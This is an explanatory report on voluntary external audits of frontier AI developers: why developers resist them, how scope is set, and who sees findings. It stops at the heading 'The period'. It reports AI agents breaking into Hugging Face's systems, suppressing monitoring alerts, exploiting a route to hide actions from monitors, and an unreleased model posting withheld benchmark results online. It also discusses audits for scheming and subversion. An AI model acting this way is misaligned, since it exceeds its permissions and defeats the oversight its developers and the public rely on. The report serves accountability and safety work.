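# Voluntary external audits of AI developers: why developers resist them, how scope is set, and who may see the findings

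## What an external audit of an AI developer is, and when it is voluntary

In an external audit of an AI developer, a body outside the company checks the developer's safety claims or practices against stated criteria, using information that the public cannot see. A developer here means a company that trains advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Outside accountants have long examined companies' books, but external audits are new in AI. Developers have published many safety promises that no law required, and outsiders have had few ways to check whether the companies kept them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six technology companies signed a White House accord promising to bring in outside assessors.

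Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI and cofounded a think tank on the subject, gives a fuller definition in *The Launch of AVERI*. He describes frontier AI auditing as a process in which a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies developers' safety and security claims and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day.) An auditor needs agreed standards to find that a developer fell short, rather than just offer an opinion, and needs non-public information to learn more than the developer has already published.

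### One promise and five ways to check it

Suppose a developer has promised to monitor all internal use of its newest model. Internal use is a real source of risk because the company's own staff and automated agents may work with a model well before the public can. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, lists monitoring of internal agents among the three areas that outside assessors should cover at a minimum.

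An external auditor would first settle what the promise means, including whether "all internal use" covers automated jobs that no person started, and whether "monitor" means that software stores a record or that somebody reads the alerts. The auditor would then ask for a list of every place where the model runs, compare it with the monitoring logs, talk to the engineers and perhaps stage some misbehaviour to see whether an alert reaches anyone. The result is a finding about which of the company's systems the monitoring covered between two dates and which it missed.

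A model evaluation differs from an audit because it tests only what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers typically put questions or scenarios to the model and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. In the running example, an evaluator might test whether the model hides its actions when it has reason to think a monitor is watching. An auditor would want that result, and an audit may include such tests, but a model could behave well in all of them while half the company used it with no monitoring. Most outside work on frontier models has so far been evaluation of this kind, which GovAI describes as testing through external interfaces before deployment.

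Government tests have mostly been model evaluations too. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given outside testers early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and final launch candidates of its o3 model. Its answer, published in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), named the American and British government institutes and three private organisations. OpenAI noted in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it entered its agreements with the two institutes voluntarily. Testing a checkpoint does not show how the developer's staff use the model, so it could not establish whether the monitoring promise was kept either.

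An internal audit can, at least in principle, settle whether a developer has kept its promise. The developer's own team can ask every question an outside auditor would, often with better access to the systems and a better understanding of them. But the team works for the company whose promise it is checking, and the public usually has to rely on the company's account of what the team found.

In certification, an outside body checks whether the company meets a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for the management of AI systems, and issues a certificate if it does. How much this helps depends on the standard. If it requires only a written monitoring policy and evidence that staff follow it, a developer might pass while some internal uses go unmonitored, even though it promised to monitor all of them.

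An external check can add to what readers learn from a developer's own claims. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on its models, with access to a private version of the report and much other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Someone who read only the public report would have had trouble reaching that second judgement.

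### Who does the auditing

Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that lobbies for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best-known outside evaluator of AI models. It says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed in its reports that free use of their products and work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Apollo Research studies whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, evaluates models for safety risks, and SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Two government bodies also test models: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain.

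Commercial firms have also entered the field. Accenture, the consulting company, evaluates Anthropic's models through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance services. Its chief executive, Desai, disclosed this interest in *Schellman CEO* (2026), a Fortune opinion piece in which she criticised the White House accord and asked who audits the AI auditors.

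How external audits of AI developers should work is unsettled, but two organisations are working on it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Brundage's think tank, tries to make outside auditing of frontier developers effective and universal. It plans some pilot audits but does not intend to audit regularly. Its donors include several current and former employees of AI developers, none of them executives, and Brundage writes that no single donor supplies most of its money. AVERI is also a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, lists minimum operating conditions for an outside evaluation and says evaluators should disclose how far a developer met them. In its disclosure on OpenAI's Astra model, for example, SecureBio reported getting four of the five business days of testing that OpenAI had agreed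 to. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Brundage calls AEF-1 a "bronze standard" and wants a far more detailed one for audits.

### What the law requires

An audit can be voluntary in two ways. The law may not require the safety measure being audited, as with the monitoring promise, and the developer may be free to refuse the audit itself. As of December 2026, both were true in most places, though some exceptions were starting to appear.

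The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can choose whether to sign, also commits signatories to using independent external evaluators. A signatory may forgo external evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The commitment covers model evaluation, so a developer could meet it without showing anyone how it monitors its staff.

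Illinois goes further. Its law, SB 315, requires the developers it covers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Until then, audits are voluntary. In 2025, California's legislature considered two bills that dealt more with auditors than with developers. SB 813, as introduced, would let state-approved private bodies certify models and would give developers who opted in some protection in civil lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill, as introduced, would require a developer to accept an audit, though amendments may have changed that.

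A federal requirement is still only a proposal. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House plan to make frontier developers embed outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI would be subject to this requirement, so its support suggests that developers do not always resist outside scrutiny.

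### From the promises of 2023 to the contracts of 2026

Seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the first joint promise at the White House in July 2023. They committed to internal and external security testing of their systems before release, with independent experts carrying out part of it. The promise covered only the testing of models and gave outsiders no role in checking whether the companies kept their other promises.

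The next large step followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in all.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). In this arrangement, called embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the developer for weeks or months, observe models during training and speak directly to employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do this too.

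Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, and conceded that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it told reporters that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls, among other things, for evaluators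 to have no other significant business with the company they examine.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed the one-page document with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

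- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The third layer, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, requires the outside party to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Tests of the model alone cannot show that, so a company could not meet its commitment with a round of them, though the phrase "auditor or evaluator" might suggest it could. On this point the text describes something close to an audit. Its weakness is that the company decides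 what is intended. A developer that had set out to monitor only its research staff could receive a clean report on that limited monitoring. None of the four layers includes publication.

The Accord is also unenforceable. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord carries no penalties and names no supervising agency, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories did acknowledge in the text that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

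Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had begun work with employee-like access. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators and mentioned early talks with Hugging Face and others. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools.

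On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first four agreements, which differ considerably. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess, one of which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Only an audit can check that kind of claim about events inside the company, and it resembles the running example. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a phase of training in which a model learns from rewards), and the two have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to find out what they miss.

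The fourth assessor, Goodfire, fits the definition of an auditor poorly. It will study the internal workings of models during training and help debug them, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI tied the whole programme to its commitments under the Accord. Several critics, including Mowshowitz, say the programme provides less access than Altman pledged in September.

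So two of the six signatories have named outside assessors. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have announced any by early December 2026, though a company can sign a contract without announcing it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Under the White House statement, the auditor would monitor "model safety", which is vaguer than the Accord's wording. This may be loose drafting, or it may allow a company to hire a model tester and treat the commitment as met.

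### Three decisions

Every voluntary audit depends on three decisions, and the developer has a large say in each because it can refuse to take part. The first is whether to be audited at all. The company with the monitoring promise could legally leave that promise unexamined, so it will weigh what it might gain from an outside check against what the check might reveal.

If a developer agrees to an audit, it and the auditor have to decide what the audit covers. "All internal use" could mean every system in the company over the past year, or one research cluster in November. They also have to decide how deeply the auditor will check. Some auditors express this depth as an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence the work can support.

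They must also decide who sees the findings. Under the Accord, the reports go to a committee of the board. Goodfire's reports go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first published assessment from inside Anthropic, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had a right to redact non-public information. The assessment discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster.

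## Why developers resist audits of measures no law requires

### Trade secrets and security

The worry about rivals that led Anthropic to redact METR's assessment also arises before an audit begins. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors.

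The fear is plausible because much of a developer's advantage is know-how, such as which training methods worked and which wasted months, and a person can remember that and take it elsewhere. An auditor can't always avoid learning it. To judge whether a model might have learned to hide from a monitor, for example, the auditor may need to know how the company trained it. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

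Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers (hired hackers who look for security holes). They suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The comparison with accounting is weak in one respect, because an accountant who audits a car maker learns little that would help a competitor build cars, while a researcher who watches a training run learns something about how to do one. There are only a few dozen evaluators, so the same people may well examine competing developers.

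Reuters' sources described two possible safeguards. Developers' staff could watch the evaluators as they work, and evaluators embedded at one developer could be barred from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so that bar would presumably apply to individuals rather than to whole organizations. Reuters gave no example of an evaluator leaking a secret, so the main evidence for the risk is that developers fear it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that in 2025 the two rivals ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the models' safeguards relaxed. They tested only public models, though, so neither had to show the other how it trains them.

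Security is a separate worry because people other than competitors might steal a developer's secrets. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told prospective investors that insiders might steal its data, people might seek jobs there under false identities, and outsiders might pressure employees to share secrets. An evaluator with employee-like access is one more person outsiders could pressure. The audit report could also help an attacker if it describes a weakness the company hasn't fixed.

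A pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how a company can limit both dangers. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises, as CNA reports. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October, after OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The delay and the summary answer most of the security objection, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's word about the fixes, which METR and Redwood had not verified.

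### Staff time and unreliable methods

An audit takes time from the engineers who understand the systems, who are usually busy building the next model. METR and Redwood were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but they spent six, over three visits. If employees must also watch the evaluators work, each hour of evaluation takes at least an hour of an employee's time. The company also has to give up this time more than once. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

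A slow audit could also delay a release, which matters a great deal to a company that believes it is in a race. But developers cause some of the delay themselves. The Hugging Face investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Well-organised records would make an audit easier for the developer. The summer pilot lasted three weeks and involved two outside researchers, which seems a modest burden for a company of OpenAI's size.

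Developers have better grounds for doubting the methods. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testing moves from a single model to a system and then to several agents working together.

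A company could therefore suffer for a fault that doesn't exist. A bad method can also produce a clean report on a dangerous model, and then most of the harm falls on the public, so developers and outsiders both have reason to want better methods. Brundage and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They propose four AI Assurance Levels and say that current practice reaches only the lowest, and that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

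But Mallen and Reuel are talking about tests meant to predict how a model will behave. Checking whether a company did the monitoring it promised may be tedious, but it requires no new science. A developer can therefore reasonably cite immature methods to refuse a verdict on whether its model is safe, but not to refuse a check on whether it did what it said.

### When a finding reaches a court

If an auditor writes down that a tenth of internal use went unmonitored, the company can't easily say later that it didn't know. In American civil cases, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other unless a legal privilege protects them, and regulators can issue subpoenas. Some laws in other industries protect audit documents, but an AI developer can't count on similar protection. Lawyers may well fear the report's date as much as its contents, because it marks when the company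 knew and had to act.

California's case against OpenAI gives an idea of how prosecutors use such material, although no audit led to it. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also cites OpenAI's admission to his office that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

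Some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to a company report that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and to a later research paper on how supervision gets harder as models become more capable. A developer's lawyer could easily conclude that the company should put less in writing. But such documents can also help a developer. Responding to the suit, OpenAI's spokesman listed the publication of detailed technical and independent reports among the steps the company had taken to address the problem.

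The state wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that it also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total could be trivial or enormous, depending on whether a court counts violations by the number of misleading statements or by the number of people who read them. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

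An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the outside investigation of that incident can't have prompted it.

Refusing an audit doesn't remove this exposure. The logs, messages and incident records exist anyway, and a prosecutor can ask for them. Ignorance is also a risky defence. OpenAI didn't notice the attack until Hugging Face reported it, and Bonta's complaint treats that failure as evidence of poor monitoring. An audit adds a clear account of the problem by a credible outsider, which makes the company's position worse if the company ignores it. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over harms to ChatGPT's users. In *Attorney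 General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, he accused the company of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings". An audit finding that nobody acted on would be such an external warning. The legal argument against audits is much weaker for a company that fixes what auditors find.

### The penalty on volunteering

Auditors who check each developer against its own promises can make a safer company look worse because it promised more. For example, if one developer has publicly promised to monitor all internal use of its models and monitors 90%, while a rival has promised nothing and monitors 40%, the auditors will report a failure only at the first.

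Consumer law can add to this penalty. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In the late 1990s the agency began applying this standard to websites' privacy policies, most of which no federal law required, starting with the web host GeoCities. The same standard might apply to safety promises. The developer that promised full monitoring has made a testable claim, while its rival hasn't. Lawyers could dispute whether the claim matters to consumers, since few people choose a chatbot based on how its developer monitors its own staff.

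Saying less gives only partial protection, however. California's second claim against OpenAI, public nuisance, rests on alleged harm to the community and would not require a broken promise. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, even though the five have made very different safety promises. Much of the complaint's opening consists of the companies' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs use this candour about danger against the companies more than any broken promise. Their theory may fail in court, but even a company that had promised nothing would have had to hire lawyers to defend itself.

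A developer could respond to the penalty by promising less, promising more vaguely, or keeping the same promises but refusing to let anyone check them.

The number of promises has grown since the first White House commitments. Sixteen companies signed another set in Seoul in May 2024, and six signed the Accord in 2026. Companies might have made more without the penalty, but nobody can observe that. In February 2026, however, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, and dropped a prominent pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributed the change to competition, and its title does not mention the courts. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for external review of the company's risk reports.

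Outright refusal is hard to find among the companies that have promised the most. Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the longest records of safety commitments, and they are the only two Accord signatories to have named outside assessors. If the penalty were the main influence on developers, those long records should make these two the most reluctant. But a long public record may also make refusal more embarrassing, and both companies had to answer for serious incidents in 2026. Six companies are too few to separate these explanations.

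Developers who fear liability for their promises seem most likely to respond by keeping them vague. A company that promises "appropriate" monitoring gets most of the credit for promising and takes little of the risk, because a critic would have to show what was appropriate. Vague wording also makes a later audit less effective without the company having to refuse one, since the auditor has no clear criterion to apply. The wording of the Accord and the 2023 commitments fits this prediction. But documents that several companies and a government must all sign tend to be vague anyway, so the wording alone doesn't show that fear of liability shaped it.

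### How companies kept the promises of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out what the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024 had done to meet them. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, then searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence.

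The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Apple had signed only in July 2024, which gave it about five months to produce evidence. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the main target for thieves. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

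These figures measure published evidence rather than conduct. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate document, even if it had excellent security that it preferred not to describe. Some signatories also barely develop models, so they had few weights to guard. The scores are best read as a record of how well companies could show, by the end of 2024, that they had kept their promises, not of how many they broke.

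Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and public reports on how companies meet them. Anthropic (2026) now describes in its online transparency hub how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, but this is still the company's own account. Publishing the details of weight security could help a thief, so an outsider with confidential access may be the only person who can give a company a meaningful score on it instead of a zero.

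### What buyers should infer from silence

Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit for what they did not disclose. Two economists argued in 1981 that buyers should treat sellers the same way. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Sanford Grossman considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it for free.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and buyers pay what they think a product is worth. If all sellers stay silent, buyers pay the average, 50. Every seller above 50 then does better by proving its quality. That leaves a silent group with an average of 25, so every seller above 25 proves its quality too. This continues until only the worst possible seller gains nothing by disclosing. Paul Milgrom reached a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), in which a salesman may leave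 things out but can't lie. The buyer's best response is to assume the worst about whatever the salesman omits.

A developer that refuses an audit doesn't suffer as much as one with a very bad report, although this logic implies that it should. Two later papers help explain why it doesn't.

Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), added a cost. Publishing information can hurt a firm even when the news is good, for instance by helping its competitors. Call the cost *c*, measured in the same units as quality. A firm of quality *q* that discloses ends up with *q* − *c*. If every firm below some threshold *t* stays silent, buyers value the silent firms at their average, *t*/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

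*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

If *c* is 10, firms below 20 stay silent and buyers value them at 10. If *c* is 40, firms below 80 stay silent and buyers value them at 40. This silent group includes many good firms, so buyers can't treat silence as proof that a firm is bad. Once *c* reaches 50, no firm gains by disclosing.

For an AI developer, *c* would include the trade secrets, staff time and legal exposure described above. By the same calculation, buyers value a silent firm at exactly *c*, so a developer that never intends to be audited benefits when everyone believes *c* is very high. This is a reason to ask for evidence when companies describe the damage an audit would do.

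Ronald Dye offered another explanation in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Investors may not know whether a firm's managers have any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. On the same scale of 0 to 100, suppose that disclosure is free but half of all firms don't know their own quality. The silent group includes these firms, whose quality averages 50, and informed firms that are hiding poor results. Informed firms stay silent if their quality is below about 41. Even if only one firm in ten doesn't know its quality, informed firms below about 24 stay silent.

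AI developers often lack information about their own systems. A developer may honestly not know, for example, every place where its newest model is running. In Dye's model firms are ignorant by chance, but a developer can choose to stay ignorant by not commissioning an audit. That choice may be attractive if a bad finding could end up in court, and outsiders can't easily tell it from honest ignorance.

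Grossman also assumes that sellers can prove their claims, but a developer that says it monitors everything can't prove it to the public without some outside check. The theory therefore applies to companies deciding whether to accept an audit and publish the result, but explains little about unverified promises, which are easy to make.

Another assumption in the models is that buyers pay for quality, but much of the harm from an unsafe AI system would fall on people who never bought it. Suppose customers value each point of safety at only a quarter of what it is worth to society. Disclosing then brings a quarter of the reward for the same cost, and the threshold rises from 2*c* to 8*c*. A cost of 10 now keeps every developer below 80 silent, as a cost of 40 did before.

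Finally, the example assumes that disclosure harms every firm equally. In practice, a company with a lot to hide faces more legal risk, and the company with the best training methods could lose more secrets. Some of the safest developers might refuse to disclose along with the most careless, so an outsider would learn little from a refusal.

### Why a developer might accept

Developers gain more from disclosure when outsiders care more about safety. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Brundage discussed insurance, procurement and investor pressure as ways to get more companies audited. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with stricter rules for defence and health. This makes sense because hospitals and armies have to trust systems they can't inspect, but so far it is mostly a proposal.

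Insurers can use audits because they can't price a risk they know nothing about. A developer with a good report might get cheaper cover, or cover it would otherwise be refused. This would work best for ordinary losses such as a data breach. It may not work for the largest risks, because insurers may not cover them at all. In their complaint, the nonprofits led by Irreplaceable Education Fund cite Anthropic's warning to investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

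Investors give developers a more immediate reason to resist audits. Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that a serious accident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its business, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Every developer therefore gains when its rivals accept audits, and would rather they carried the burden. This may be why a company that could volunteer might prefer a law covering everyone, as OpenAI did when it backed the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has been more willing to go first on audits than on other measures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, while its other proposals for pacing AI development depend on the whole industry joining in.

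Legislators also put pressure on developers. A company that already has outside assessors can help shape a law like the FRONTIER Act, or argue that such a law is unnecessary. OpenAI linked its November agreements to the White House Accord, so politics clearly had some influence on them.

Employees have pushed for outside scrutiny since at least June 2024, when current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). Companies compete hard for researchers, so an audit might help keep those who worry about safety. It can also cause conflict between them and their employer. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive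 information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. OpenAI disputed this. One of the dismissed researchers said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would be a serious problem for an auditor who depends on interviews.

The best reason to accept a voluntary audit may be that outsiders find faults while they are still easy to fix. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies in some cases disclosed their agents' escapes from test environments only after independent researchers had discovered them. The summer pilot at OpenAI involved two visitors, took a few weeks, and produced a list of weaknesses in the system meant to catch such behaviour. OpenAI said the findings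 helped it strengthen its safeguards. If an attacker or one of OpenAI's own agents had found the hidden route past the monitors first, the company might have learned of it from the victim, as it did with Hugging Face.

A developer that can opt out of outside review also has some influence over what the reviewers write. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

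## Setting the scope of an audit

A developer that accepts an audit can still greatly influence the result when it and the auditor agree on the scope. A narrow scope isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, because the auditor has only a few people and a few months, and the developer has secrets to protect and engineers it needs for other work. But the public may learn very little from an accurate report if the audit covered only the parts of the company where problems were unlikely.

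### Choosing the claims

An auditor needs a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "our software records everything our newest model does inside the company", rather than "we take monitoring seriously". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside testers state what kind of claim each test is meant to support: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how several models compare under the same conditions. The playbook leaves aside claims about misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions, but less than six months later OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine mostly such claims.

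Apollo Research's part of the November programme is built around four of them. Mowshowitz reproduces OpenAI's list, which comes to this:

1. Training gave models no incentive for subversion.
2. Models do not turn to subversion even under demanding tests and red teaming (staged attacks).
3. No model has tried subversion while in use inside the company.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

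Apollo had proposed nearly the same list in October. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists these four claims as what a developer must be able to say with confidence to keep building frontier AI safely. So the auditor had a large part in choosing them, which is a good sign. Apollo's announcement of the work, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), also phrases them as open questions, such as whether training incentivizes subversion.

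The claims are still narrow because Apollo defines subversion as an attempt by a model to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. Helping a criminal design a weapon, or lying to a customer about a finished task, would not necessarily count.

The four claims also depend on one another. If the developer left a tenth of internal use unmonitored, an auditor who finds no attempted subversion in the records still knows nothing about that tenth. The third claim requires monitoring to cover all internal use, but none of the four includes that condition. If the fourth claim is false, a clean result on the others is weaker evidence, because a model may have hidden its reasoning from the people looking for subversion.

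### One model or the whole company

An audit can examine a model, the system around it (its tools, filters and monitors), or the organisation that runs both. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing the organisation. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. They accept that a single audit may specialise, as long as auditors together cover a company's digital systems, computing hardware and decision-making.

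They also list four kinds of risk that audits should cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. OpenAI's November assessments concentrate on unintended behaviour. None of the four assessments seems to examine whether a thief could copy the company's model weights, the area in which Wang and colleagues found the least published evidence. A limited scope is understandable in a first phase, but a reader who hears that four independent organisations have assessed OpenAI might assume that they covered more.

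An assessment can cover whole companies, though in less depth. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything. But METR relied partly on what the companies told it, and two months spread over several companies left little time to check.

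The parties also have to decide whether the audit covers the company's internal use of its models. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise long before release, for instance if a model starts running without authorisation inside the company or tampers with its successor. Other risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo gives the example of whether the company's monitors cover all deployments.

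Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 support this view. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that both involved models the public could not use. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, found a way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed both incidents.

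Developers have a fair objection to audits that cover internal use. They deliberately remove safeguards in internal tests to see what a model will do, so an auditor who counted every instance of bad behaviour would include many that mean little. The auditor can deal with this by asking whether the behaviour stayed inside the test and whether anyone noticed it. If the developer instead excludes internal use altogether, the audit misses the part of the business that outsiders know least about.

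### The period

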